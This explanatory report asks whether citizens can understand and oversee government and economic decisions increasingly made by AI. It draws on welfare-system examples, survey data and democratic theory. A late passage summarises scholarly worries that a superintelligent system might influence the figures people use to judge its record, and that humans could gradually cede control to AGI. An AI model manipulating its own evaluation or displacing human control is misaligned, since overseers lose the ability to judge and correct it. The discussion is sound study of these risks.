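# Can citizens still understand an economy and a state increasingly run by AI?

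## What would citizens need to understand about an AI-run economy and state?

Democratic oversight is the ability of citizens, directly or through representatives, courts and the press, to judge and correct those who hold power. The idea follows from democracy itself, which Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues define in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* as government in which political power lies with the people rather than a monarch or an oligarchy. Citizens exercise oversight when they vote a government out, appeal against a tax bill or tell a newspaper about a failing hospital. To do any of these things, they need to know something about what the people in charge have done.

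Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that used to need human judgement, such as checking a document, estimating a risk or drafting a letter. Most current systems use machine learning, in which a program extracts patterns from many past cases instead of following rules a programmer wrote by hand. As these systems take over work in public offices and firms, citizens may find it harder to learn who made a decision and why. Summerfield and colleagues list the loss of human accountability as a possible threat to the foundations of democracy. Some writers fear a wider "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose control over the institutions around them.

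In a hypothetical case, a couple with two children receives a state benefit of 900 a month. The welfare agency writes to say that it is cutting the payment to 600 because their income has risen. Their income has not actually risen. An employer paid the father three months of overdue wages at once, and an AI system that the agency bought from a software company classified the lump sum as a pay rise and cut the benefit. Who would need to understand what before someone could correct this mistake and prevent the next one?

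### Three kinds of understanding

Mechanism knowledge is knowing how a system produces its outputs, for example that a chatbot generates text from learned patterns, or that the benefit system compares payments into a bank account with past cases of undeclared income. Effects knowledge is knowing what a system does to people, including who gains, who loses and how often it errs. In the invented case, that means knowing how many households lost money, what share of them lost it wrongly, and whether families with irregular wages fare worse than others. Accountability knowledge is knowing who is responsible for a system and how people can contest, change or stop its decisions. In the same case, that includes knowing which minister answers for the cuts and which tribunal hears appeals.

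This division is specific to this report. It is useful because people can have one kind of understanding without the others. An engineer at the software company may know the model in detail but not know how long the family has to appeal. A welfare adviser may win appeals for years without knowing what machine learning is. A survey finding that the public "does not understand AI" therefore means little unless we know which kind of understanding its questions tested.

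### Why such systems are hard to see into

A system is opaque when an observer cannot follow its workings or reasons. In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced opacity in machine learning to three sources, which need different remedies.

One source of opacity is deliberate secrecy, as when a firm guards a trade secret or a state keeps its methods from the public. The US government publishes an inventory of its AI uses, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report theirs. Another source is lack of technical training. A Peruvian law on digital voting systems requires that source code be shared with political organisations, but a party without a programmer will learn very little from it. Burrell's last source is the scale and complexity of machine learning. She used the example of a neural network, a program made of many simple connected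 units, that recognises handwritten digits. The network works well and its internal numbers can be inspected, but those numbers do not correspond to steps a person would recognise, such as "look for a loop at the top".

Publication removes secrecy, and education or a hired expert makes up for missing training, but these remedies do little about complexity. If the family's benefit depended on thousands of weighted signals, the agency could publish all of them and a trained reader might still be unable to give a short, true reason for the cut.

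However, this kind of complexity mainly blocks mechanism knowledge. An auditor can count wrongful cuts by checking a sample of households against their payslips, without examining the model. Whether citizens can find out who signed the contract with the software company depends on law and record-keeping, not on how complex the model is. Where effects knowledge or accountability knowledge is missing, secrecy and neglect are the most likely causes.

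### How much of the work AI already does

Most rich democracies now use AI somewhere in government. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found in *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) that 35 of the 36 governments it surveyed reported using AI in at least one area. Twenty-seven used it in public services and 13 to support policymaking. The answers cover 2023 and 2024, and neither Germany nor the United States took part. A single use is enough to count, so the survey doesn't measure how many decisions depend on AI.

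The American inventory fills part of the gap. It lists 3,611 uses for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, and agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). A Brookings researcher told FedScoop that some of that growth may reflect better reporting. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) describes individual states also using AI in handling unemployment claims, court cases, prescriptions and permits.

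For oversight, what each system is allowed to do matters more than how many systems there are. Some advise an official who then decides, while others make decisions that take effect without an official. In Michigan, an AI tool checks applications for food aid and flags possible errors before approval. It ran 17,500 of these reviews in three months, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, and state officials insist that a caseworker remains responsible for every decision. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions similarly states in its *Personal information charter* that it does not use AI to replace human judgement in determining or denying a payment, although it does use automated processing in some decisions. In November 2026, the department was testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for staff to review, according to IBTimes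 UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

Norway has gone further, and its welfare agency, Nav, decides some applications for child benefit, unemployment benefit and retirement pension with no person involved. Nav calls this automated processing, a term that also covers fixed rules written into code, so these decisions may not involve machine learning. Courts can also rule against automated decisions. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), South Africa's High Court found the automated vetting of one social grant unconstitutional, a ruling now under appeal.

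The line between advice and decision is less clear than official statements suggest. According to the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, DWP staff review claims for advance payments that a model scores above a set threshold, so the score determines which claims are reviewed even where a person decides the outcome. Governments are also beginning to try "agentic" systems, which plan and carry out a chain of steps towards a goal with little supervision. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes a shift from tools that support decisions to systems that act. The boldest plan is that of the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy. In April 2026 it announced that half of its government sectors and services would move within two years to agentic AI for "autonomous execution and decision-making" (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils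 framework to deploy agentic AI*).

Companies already routinely make decisions about people without human involvement. The standard examples from the ICO, Britain's data regulator, are an online credit decision and a recruitment aptitude test (*Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement*). It is harder to establish how much of firms' work AI does overall, partly because firms themselves may not know. The OECD cites a 2025 survey in which 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions to language models, while employees in 90% of the firms used personal AI tools for work. Models that forecast which occupations are most exposed to AI also differ widely, according to the preprint *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026).

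"AI-run" thus describes where the economy and the state may be heading. In most democracies today, an AI system's decisions still pass through an official, at least formally, before they affect a household.

### What the claimant, the voter and the legislator need to know

To get her 300 a month back, the mother in the invented case needs to know that the agency has made a decision she can challenge, what income figure it used, and where and by when to send her appeal. CPAG's *You reap what you code* (2023) reports that British judges have repeatedly criticised benefit letters for leaving out such things as the section of the law behind a decision, the earlier decision it changed, the ground for the change and the date it took effect. A British claimant who waits more than 13 months can start a revision only on specific grounds. The DWP tells claimants when it may have made an automated decision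 in their case and how to ask for a human review, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). Nearly all of this is accountability knowledge. She also needs one piece of mechanism knowledge, that the lump sum triggered the cut, because otherwise she won't think to send the payslips.

A voter who wants to judge the minister needs to know how often the system makes mistakes, and appeals alone can't show that. Suppose that the system cut 10,000 benefits last year, that 1,000 households appealed and that 600 won. The minister could announce an error rate of 6% (600 of 10,000 cuts) and the opposition 60% (600 of 1,000 appeals). Both calculations are correct, but the true error rate could be anywhere from 6% to 96%, because nobody has checked the 9,000 cuts that were not appealed. To narrow that range, someone independent has to reassess a random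 sample of all the cuts by hand. The voter also needs to know how often the caseworkers who did the job before made mistakes, and to have some idea of whether the minister knew of the system's errors and could have stopped them.

Even an accurate error rate can mislead. A finance writer pointed out to Blake that the main American measure of payment errors in food aid leaves out eligible people whom a state wrongly turned away, so a state could improve its figure while a family that qualifies goes without. Michigan has not disclosed how often its own tool wrongly flags a case.

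A legislator needs to know which part to change. If the statute counts wages in the month they arrive, the system applied the law correctly and a better model would make the same cut, so parliament has to amend the definition of income. If the statute spreads back pay over the months in which the father earned it, the fault lies in the software or in the contract under which the agency bought it, and a new statute would not fix it. The legislator therefore needs to know more about how the system works than the claimant or the voter does, specifically what information goes in, what rule applies and who set the threshold. Knowing the numerical weights inside the model would not help.

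Legislators also need to know how effects differ between groups, but they do not always get this information. In October 2026 the British MP Ben Spencer asked how many benefit claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristics such as sex, race and disability. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), contained none of these figures. It described procedure instead, stating that the department does not use such models to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. Given the word "directly", models could still send claims to staff first.

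The three lists hardly overlap. Knowing the appeal deadline doesn't help a voter judge the minister's competence. A national error rate may encourage the mother to appeal, but the tribunal will decide her case based on her husband's wages. If a bank's software had refused the same couple a loan, there would be no minister to vote out. The couple would need to know which regulator supervises the bank, and the voter would need to know whether that regulator does its job.

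### Who has to hold the knowledge

No single person in the example needs all three lists, and it would be odd to demand that every citizen master them. Each individual can have the understanding, or it can be spread across a population, so that one person knows about benefits, another knows about credit scoring, and each speaks up when the subject arises. Institutions can also hold it, such as a court, an audit office, a newspaper with a specialist reporter, or a parliamentary committee with its own staff.

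How to read the evidence depends on which of these one has in mind. Even if people average only 20% on a quiz, there may be somebody who knows the answer to each question. An audit office could also lose its only machine-learning specialists, and no opinion poll would show it. Individuals do need to know some things themselves, however. Nobody can appeal on the mother's behalf unless she or someone near her realises that an appeal is possible.

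Knowledge scattered among people or held by institutions also has to exist before anyone can use it. In the OECD survey, only 10 of 36 countries reported measuring the impact of AI uses in government, 11 audited systems after deployment, and 8 had a feedback or complaint mechanism for citizens. These figures describe procedures and do not measure anyone's understanding. But where a government has never measured what a system does, voters' ignorance of its error rate is not a failure of education, because the ministry may not know the rate either.

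### What would count as a useful measure

If a welfare agency responds to complaints by enclosing a one-page explanation with every letter, claimants may say they understand the system better. This is weak evidence that they do, because people tend to believe they understand how something works until they are asked to explain it. The explanation is useful if claimants do better when their understanding is tested. For example, a mother whose benefits were cut should be able to say which payment caused the cut and when her time to appeal runs out.

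Any gain in understanding also has to last until people vote. Elections may be four or five years apart, and a voter who could follow the error figures at a briefing but has forgotten them by polling day will judge the minister no better than before. A measure also has to reach many voters, which is hard if it works through small groups or personal contact. The leaflet goes only to people who have already lost money, so most of those who will vote on the minister never see it.

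Finally, a useful measure changes what citizens can do. For example, more households with a good case appeal and win, voters can tell a careful minister from a careless one, or a legislator gets the figures and amends the right rule. This test can conflict with the first. An automatic human check of every cut above 200 would have restored the family's money without anyone learning anything, and for the family that might well be the better policy. But voters would be as uninformed as before, and would depend on the agency to keep the check in place.

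## Does democracy need citizens who understand what they oversee?

Political theorists have disagreed for a century about how much the citizens of a democracy need to know. Some judge by results and ask whether ill-informed voters end up with worse governments. On this view, if a welfare agency reliably corrected its own mistakes, voters might not need to understand its software. Others think people have a right to understand the power that officials hold over them, even when the officials use it well.

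### Lippmann and Dewey

The American journalist Walter Lippmann believed that citizens could not do what democratic theory required of them. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), he compared the private citizen to "a deaf spectator in the back row", who knows that the events on stage affect him but can't follow them. Lippmann studied public affairs for a living and still had no time to form an opinion on every question before the country. He had never met anyone who had the time, whether a president or a professor of political science, and he concluded that the "omnicompetent citizen" of democratic theory did not exist.

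He also doubted that schools could produce one. A 500-page civics textbook he read covered twelve problems of city government in eleven pages, without explaining how someone with a job and children was to keep up with any of it. The problems would also have changed by the time the pupils could vote. At best, schools could teach a way of approaching new problems.

Lippmann's alternative was a division of labour. People who know a problem from the inside act on it. Everyone else is a bystander, who steps in only when things go visibly wrong, by backing either the people in office or their opponents. The same person can be an insider on one matter and a bystander on another. Three years earlier, in *Public Opinion*, Lippmann had also proposed bureaus of experts to collect facts for decision-makers. His bystander needs rough effects knowledge and has to know who is in charge, but doesn't need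 mechanism knowledge.

The philosopher John Dewey gave the best-known reply to Lippmann in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). Dewey agreed that the world had become too connected for anyone to grasp all the consequences of public decisions. But he rejected Lippmann's remedy, arguing that experts who lose touch with ordinary people also lose sight of the needs they are supposed to serve. The person wearing a shoe knows that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. On this view, citizens can leave investigations to others, but they have to be able to judge what the findings mean for their common life, and they learn to do so by talking to each other. Levine, in *democracy as education, education for democracy*, reports that Dewey defined democracy as any process by which a community collectively learns.

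Both men left knowledge of mechanisms to specialists, but they differed over who knows the effects. Dewey's argument is strong in the case of the couple whose benefit fell from 900 to 600, because they were affected by late wages that nobody at the agency knew about. It is weaker where people can't tell that they have been harmed. A job applicant whom a program ranks too low to interview gets the same letter as every other rejected applicant, and only someone with the records of many applicants can find out that the ranking is unfair.

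### Why one voter has little reason to learn

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs explained that citizens might stay ignorant even if they could learn, because one vote almost never decides an election. Suppose the mother in the benefit example has a free evening. She can collect payslips for her appeal, which may win back 300 a month, or read an audit of the benefit system to vote more wisely. If a better government would be worth 10,000 to her and her vote has one chance in ten million of bringing it about, the expected gain from reading the audit is at most 0.001. Political scientists call her decision to skip it rational ignorance.

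This reasoning applies to some kinds of understanding more than to others. Someone who knows the appeal deadline benefits personally, but knowing how often the system makes mistakes across the country mostly helps other people, so each voter can leave it to someone else to find out.

Jeffrey Friedman's *Ignorance, Yes. Rational, No* (Cato Unbound, 2013) objects that the theory of rational ignorance works only if voters know how little one vote counts and decide for that reason not to learn. If they don't know this, their ignorance must have another explanation, such as a belief that they already know enough. The reason matters to anyone trying to inform voters, because hearing that an audit exists might persuade a voter to read it if she had no idea that the system made mistakes, but not if she had already chosen not to read it.

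### How voters manage with little knowledge

If voters have little reason to learn, it matters a great deal whether they can choose well anyway. Many political scientists think they can, by using information shortcuts, which are cues, such as an endorsement by a known group, that let people without the underlying knowledge choose much as informed people would. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters* (2023) lists other cues that researchers have proposed, including party labels and voters' own finances. According to Newswise (1998), the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argued that a reasoned choice requires the ability to predict an action's consequences, which is much less than full information.

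Lupia's main evidence came from California, where voters faced five competing ballot measures on insurance reform in November 1988. The insurance industry sponsored some of them, trial lawyers sponsored another, and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader sponsored Proposition 103. Neither main party had united behind any measure, so voters couldn't follow their party. The campaigns spent more than $80 million, and the industry spent some of its money through groups that looked like consumer organisations. In a *Los Angeles Times* poll that October, 50% of respondents supported Nader's measure and 28% supported Proposition 104, the industry's own plan.

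In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) quizzed voters on what five ballot measures contained, such as which would limit lawyers' fees, and asked them what position the insurance industry had taken. On Proposition 103, voters who did badly on the quiz but knew the industry's position voted almost exactly like well-informed voters who also knew it, with a gap of less than one percentage point. Among voters who did badly and didn't know the industry's position, the gap was 49 points. On the other four measures, the gap was at most about 2 points for voters who knew the industry's position and between 8 and 35 points for those who didn't.

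The quiz tested what the proposed laws contained, which is closer to mechanism than effects knowledge, since it had no questions about what would happen to premiums. Its scoring was also generous. A voter who left answers blank could earn points for not ticking the wrong measures, while one who ticked "don't know" earned none. If blanks earn nothing and wrong answers lose a point, the gap for voters with the shortcut widens to between 3 and 8 points, still much less than the 11 to 36 points for voters without it. But Lupia did not decide who learned the industry's position, so voters who knew it may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how closely they followed the campaign.

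Lupia and McCubbins also worked out when a shortcut should fail. Lupia (2004), in *The Democratic Dilemma*, describes experiments in which a volunteer earns a dollar for predicting a coin toss correctly and an adviser, who may lie, tells her "heads" or "tails". Suppose the adviser has seen the coin. With probability c he profits from her success and tells the truth; otherwise he profits from her failure and lies. If she follows his advice, she will be right with probability c, so the advice beats guessing only if c is more than one half. Now suppose there is also a probability v that someone checks the message and gives her the true result whatever the adviser said. She will then be right with probability v + (1 − v)c. If c is 0.4 and v is 0.5, this probability is 0.7, so following the adviser beats guessing even though he is more likely than not to profit from her failure. A large enough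 penalty for lying has a similar effect.

Without such checks, people follow a speaker who they believe shares their interests and knows the subject. They choose well only if both beliefs are correct. Bartels, in *The Irrational Electorate*, gives an example of a doubtful shortcut for judging shared interests. In 1976 President Gerald Ford bit into a tamale without removing the husk, and the political scientist Samuel Popkin suggested that this gave Mexican-American voters good reason to be suspicious of him. Bartels replied that nobody knows whether Ford cared less about these voters than his rival did.

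A later study in California found that a good cue did not necessarily help. Proposition 7, in 2008, would have made utilities generate half their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. In *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins report an exit poll of 1,002 voters in San Diego. Interviewers asked whether they favoured much more renewable energy even at higher prices and, several minutes later, how they had voted. About 26% had voted against their stated preference. Voters who knew that the energy companies opposed the measure, that it set no limit on bills, or what its main target was were no better at matching their vote to their preference than those who knew nothing about it. Among supporters of renewable energy, 36% had voted no, perhaps because people tend to reject a complicated measure when in doubt. Some may instead have liked the aim but thought this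 law a bad one, in which case their votes were not mistakes.

Voters deciding about an AI system in government need advice from someone whose interests they can guess and who knows how the system performs. Finding someone with that knowledge is often the harder part. If neither a welfare agency nor the supplier of its AI system has measured how often the system wrongly cuts benefits, an endorsement from either shows voters which side it is on, but not how often the system errs.

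### How better-informed people would vote

If shortcuts generally worked well, teaching people more about politics would hardly change their votes. Bartels tested this in *Uninformed Votes* (1996), using surveys taken after the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. For example, his method uses the vote of a woman who is well informed about politics to estimate how a less informed woman of the same age, income and religion would have voted if she had known more. Bartels made this comparison statistically across all respondents and then recalculated each election's result.

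An average voter's probability of choosing a given candidate differed by about ten percentage points from what it would have been with full information. Only some of these errors cancelled out. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. An incumbent who would have received 48% from fully informed voters could therefore win with nearly 53%.

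Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied a similar method to policy opinions and found that surveys often misrepresent what the public would want if it knew more, partly because some social groups know much less about politics than others. A survey about AI in welfare offices may therefore understate how strongly poorer people would object to a system if they knew what it did to them.

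All such simulations assume that uninformed people, if they learned more, would think like the informed people who match them in the survey data. But people who follow politics closely may also differ in temperament or upbringing, which the survey may not have recorded. The political scientist Robert Erikson doubted Althaus's results partly because the simulated public seemed inconsistent, wanting fewer government services but more taxation, according to *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ*. Bartels's conclusion also weakens when turnout is added to the model. More knowledge then mainly makes people more likely to vote and strengthens the leanings they already had, and the few changed votes largely cancel out. These studies measured general political knowledge, so they can't show how much any of the three kinds of understanding would change a vote about AI.

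Perhaps voters need only judge whether life has improved and reward or punish the government accordingly. This requires only effects knowledge, but Bartels and his colleague Christopher Achen argue that even this is difficult. In the summer of 1916, sharks killed four people off New Jersey, and beach resorts lost much of their trade. That autumn, according to Bartels, President Woodrow Wilson lost as much as 10% of his expected vote in towns where the attacks happened. Voters also punished presidents' parties for droughts and very wet weather. The political scientists Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall later looked at other shark attacks and found little sign that they affect elections, so the New Jersey case may be a coincidence. If Achen and Bartels are right, though, the voters knew what had happened to them but lacked accountability knowledge, because they blamed someone who could not have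 prevented it.

People who follow politics can also be wrong about effects. In a 1988 survey, most strong Democrats said that inflation had got worse under the Republican president Ronald Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. In 1996 most Republicans said that the budget deficit had grown under the Democrat Bill Clinton, but it had shrunk from $255 billion to $22 billion. Bartels notes that such errors are often most common among people who are otherwise well informed.

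### Condorcet's jury theorem

A large electorate might still decide well if its members' mistakes cancelled out. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved what is now called the jury theorem, which shows when this happens. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question with one right answer, and each is independently right with probability p. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). If p is 0.6, this comes to 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, so the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter.

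To see why larger groups do better still, start with 2m + 1 voters and add two more. The newcomers can change the outcome only if the others have split m + 1 to m and both newcomers join the losing side. Let N be the number of ways in which the original voters can split like this. The wrong side leads by one vote with probability N pᵐqᵐ⁺¹, and the newcomers then rescue the right answer with probability p². The right side leads by one vote with probability N pᵐ⁺¹qᵐ, and the newcomers then spoil it with probability q². Adding them therefore changes the majority's chance of being right by

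N pᵐqᵐ⁺¹ × p² − N pᵐ⁺¹qᵐ × q² = N pᵐ⁺¹qᵐ⁺¹(p − q).

This is positive if p is above one half and negative if p is below it. As the group grows, the share of right votes settles closer to p, so the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% in the first case and 0% in the second.

If 1,001 voters are each right 51% of the time, on average about 510.5 of them are right. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically differs from this average, is the square root of 1,001 × 0.51 × 0.49, or about 15.8. The majority is wrong if 500 or fewer voters are right, which is roughly ten votes, or 0.63 standard deviations, below the average. By the usual bell-curve approximation, the majority is right about 74% of the time.

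| Number of voters | Each is right 51% of the time | Each is right 49% of the time | All follow one source that is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 58% | 42% | 70% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% | 70% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% | 70% |

If voters know even a little, the majority is therefore much more likely to be right than any one of them, but if they are slightly prone to error, it is much more likely to be wrong. The last column covers voters who are not independent. If everyone copies the same newspaper or chatbot, a million votes carry no more information than one. Bartels considers this the theorem's main weakness in practice, because millions of people can misread the same fact or see the same advertisement.

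Even a small group of followers can have this effect. Suppose that 101 of the 1,001 voters copy the source, while the other 900 decide for themselves and are right 51% of the time. On average the 900 split 459 to 441 in favor of the right answer, and when the source is wrong, the 101 followers can easily overturn that lead of 18. The majority is then right about 70% of the time overall, the same as if everyone had copied the source. In an electorate of 10,001, if a tenth of the voters followed the source, the majority's accuracy would fall from 98% to 70%.

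The theorem holds for any kind of understanding that makes voters slightly better than chance, as long as it is relevant to the question and they acquire it separately. It does not apply to questions that have no right answer, such as whether a welfare agency should accept slower payments in return for fewer errors.

### Should knowledgeable people have more votes?

If ignorance does harm elections, one remedy is to give the ignorant less say. The philosopher Jason Brennan defends this idea, called epistocracy (rule by the knowledgeable), in *Against Democracy* (2016). He compares the electorate to a jury. It would be unjust to punish a defendant on the verdict of jurors who had ignored the evidence. Voters also impose their decisions on people who have not agreed to them, so Brennan argues that those people have a right to a competent electorate. Since many voters know very little, a state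 could give extra votes to citizens who pass a test of political knowledge. It could also let everyone vote and take the test, and calculate what the public would have chosen if fully informed, much as Althaus did with survey answers.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who has also proposed a citizens' assembly on AI, replies that a large and varied group can reason better than a few experts. On a committee reviewing the benefit system, one programmer may find a fault in the data, but a second will probably look in the same places. A shop worker with irregular pay may be the only member to ask what happens when wages arrive late. This is a good argument for including such people in the discussion, but it is less convincing as a defence of elections, because most voters never discuss the matter with anyone unlike themselves.

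David Estlund, another philosopher, argues that knowing more doesn't give someone the right to rule, and calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know better than her patient what he should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to give him orders. A knowledge test would also favour the groups that already know more, and Althaus's findings suggest that this would bias policy. Brennan answers that the state could correct for differences between groups. But somebody would have to write the test and choose the corrections, and the government of the day would have an interest in both.

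If the test were about AI, the choice of questions would matter a great deal. Questions about how neural networks work would give extra votes to engineers, while the mother who knows what the system did to her family might fail. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, argues that many decisions about AI concern its effects on things like privacy and jobs, and are less technical than people assume. She also sets out the case for relying on experts, who don't settle scientific questions by vote and can act faster than a public consultation. Their expertise is a reason to ask engineers whether a system works, but it doesn't make them better judges of how many wrongful cuts a society should tolerate.

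### Understanding and legitimacy

Several philosophers think that government by an AI system might lack legitimacy, or the right to rule, even if everybody knew that the system made better decisions than any minister or electorate.

John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could accept. Those who use that power therefore owe citizens reasons they can follow, which Rawls called public reason. Unlike "Your score was above 0.7", the statement "We reduced your benefit because your income rose" is such a reason, even when it is false, because the mother can understand it and show that it is wrong. This requires modest mechanism knowledge, namely what rule the agency applied and why the rule exists. Rawls meant the demand mainly for constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, so it may not cover every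 detail of a benefit system.

Jürgen Habermas was more concerned with how a law is made, and held that legitimate law must come from discussion among free and equal citizens. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that whether citizens can follow a law's reasons and whether they took part in making it are separate tests. If an AI system drafted a clear benefits law and parliament passed it without debate, citizens could follow its reasons but would have had no part in making it. To take part, they need accountability knowledge, such as who is preparing the law and when they can object, and enough effects knowledge to have something to say.

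In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher applies such concerns to government by algorithm, which he calls algocracy. He starts from the premise that legitimate procedures must let people take part in public decisions and understand them. He argues that as algorithms become more useful, they rely more on patterns that people can't follow, so governments that depend on them will gradually shut citizens out, even if they publish everything and protect privacy. He considers having people review the decisions, or using technology to improve human understanding, but doubts that either would preserve real participation without giving up the algorithms' benefits.

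His argument requires citizens to know more about how systems work than the other arguments do. One objection is that citizens have never understood most of what a ministry does and have judged it by its results. But a system with a low error rate could still single out people by birthplace, and an error count alone might not reveal this. Citizens, or someone acting for them, at least need to know what information the system uses.

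Seth Lazar's requirement is easier to meet. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, he argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to tell whether those in power are using it properly and have the authority to do so. The powerful therefore owe an explanation to the whole community, not only to the person affected. In the benefit case, people outside the agency must be able to find out who authorised the system, what rule it is supposed to apply and whether it does. Most of this is accountability knowledge, with some mechanism knowledge, and not every voter needs it.

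Under some theories of authority, citizens need no insight into the system. Rost describes Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people act on their own reasons better than they otherwise would. People can judge this from its record, which requires effects knowledge. Philip Pettit, by contrast, thinks people are unfree whenever someone could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. A kind and accurate AI ruler would still dominate its subjects unless they could effectively contest its decisions, which requires accountability knowledge.

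Rost argues that all of these theories assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Central banks show how much inequality the theories allow. Few legislators could build a bank's economic models, but with help from staff economists they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and appoint someone else. Rost then imagines a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human institution, with authority over one limited area and a legal duty to accept human overrides. He tests this arrangement against six requirements, including legitimacy, accountability and resilience, and finds deep failures on four. Normally one safeguard can make up for another, as when a secretive bank still has to answer to parliament. With a superintelligence, several safeguards would weaken together, because each depends on people being able to judge what the system does. It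 might even influence the figures people use to judge its record.

Rost distinguishes incomprehensibility, where people could never follow such a system's reasons, from opacity, where they merely lack the tools to do so today. He accepts that his verdict on legitimacy would change substantially if the problem turned out to be opacity, but he expects incomprehensibility, since a system confined to reasoning that humans can follow would lose its advantage. This doesn't quite follow, because finding an answer and justifying it are different tasks. Someone who could never draw up a national rail timetable can still check that no two trains need the same platform at once. A superintelligence might likewise reach a policy by steps that nobody could follow and then defend it with reasons that anyone could check. It is unclear whether it could do so for most political decisions, especially where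 the case for a policy rests on thousands of small considerations.

People could also give up control long before a system became impossible to understand. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2023) consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds the median human at any cognitive task. If it governed well, clubs, workplaces and public agencies would have good reason to let it carry out their rules, then write the rules, and eventually choose their goals. Lazar and Pascal don't think an off switch would prevent this, because decades of research on automation show that people who supervise a machine often fail to step in at the critical moment. They want institutions run by people to exercise control in practice, which they think may require changes to constitutional democracy.

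## How much do people understand about science and AI today?

Researchers have tested the public's knowledge of science for decades but have only recently begun to ask about AI. The science surveys are therefore the best guide to how much technical knowledge a population picks up and how quickly that changes. The first major American survey took place in 1957, a few months before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, according to *Civic Scientific Literacy in the United States in 2016* (Miller, 2016). Science literacy means knowledge of scientific facts, methods and institutions, but most survey questions have been about facts.

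### The Oxford scale and civic scientific literacy

In 1988 the political scientist Jon Miller, who ran many of the later American surveys, and the British researcher John Durant developed a short quiz called the Oxford scale. Most of its items are statements, such as "Electrons are smaller than atoms" or "All radioactivity is man-made". People answer true, false or don't know, and get a point for each correct answer. Jane Gregory, writing for SciDev.Net, recalls that the 1988 British survey also asked whether insects have eight legs and whether boiling makes radioactive milk safe. The public did not score well. *The public understanding of science* (Durant, Evans and Thomas, 1989) reported the research in *Nature*, and surveys in many other countries have since used some of the same questions.

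Miller mainly wanted to know whether people could follow a public debate about science, an ability he calls civic scientific literacy. Embryonic stem cells, for example, became a political issue years after most American adults had left school. Those who already understood the structure of a cell and the role of DNA could make sense of a newspaper article about the dispute. Miller's test therefore covers basic ideas such as molecules, DNA and simple probability, and he counts people as literate if they know enough of them to follow the science pages of the *New York Times*. His test and the Oxford scale come closest to measuring mechanism knowledge, although they cover how nature works rather than how any particular technology does.

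### What is wrong with the quizzes

Critics doubt that such a short quiz is reliable, meaning that it would rank people in the same order if they took it again. The main American version has nine questions, and Americans answered an average of 5.8 correctly in 2014, according to *Science Literacy* (2016), a review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Suppose all nine questions were true-or-false, Anna knows four answers, Ben knows six, and both guess the rest. Anna would still outscore Ben about one time in seven, and they would tie about one time in five.

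Guessing makes the public look better informed than it is, even though individual luck evens out when thousands of people take the quiz. If 62% of people get a true-or-false question right and nobody answers "don't know", perhaps only 24% know the answer, because half of the other 76% would guess correctly.

Many people answer "don't know" in surveys, and some groups do so more than others. Bauer, Allum and Steve Miller (2007) report in *What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research* that women seem more likely than men to admit ignorance instead of guessing. In Jon Miller's 2016 survey, 36% of men and 20% of women counted as scientifically literate, and part of that gap may exist because men are more willing to guess.

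Many of the items are also easy. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that built a harder test of "ordinary science intelligence", found that questions like the one about electrons mainly distinguish among people with low scores on its scale. Questions that require reasoning with numbers better distinguish among everyone else. But experts can struggle with the easy items too. When more than 500 scientists took the survey for *Science and the public*, they found the questions problematic, especially those in their own field, perhaps because specialists know the exceptions.

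A wrong answer to a science survey question doesn't always show ignorance. In 2014, only 49% of Americans agreed that humans developed from earlier species of animals. The National Science Board, which publishes the official American results, has left this question and one about the big bang out of its assessment since 2010 because they may measure personal belief, according to NCSE's *Evolution in Science and Engineering Indicators 2016*. A question about the evolution of elephants was a better test of what people knew.

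For democratic oversight, the biggest weakness of the quizzes is that they hardly cover how scientific institutions work, such as who funds research, who checks it and what happens when scientists disagree. Huxster, Slater and Landrum (2021), in *The Development and Validation of the Social Enterprise of Science Index (SESI)*, found only one earlier test that covered this in any depth, and developed another with 25 questions. Their test comes closer to measuring accountability knowledge, though it is about science and not government. In a pilot with 108 people recruited online, who were better educated than Americans in general, scores on an early version had a correlation of 0.74 with scores on the ordinary science intelligence test. People who know scientific facts and methods tend to know about the institutions too, but almost half of the variation in scores remains unexplained.

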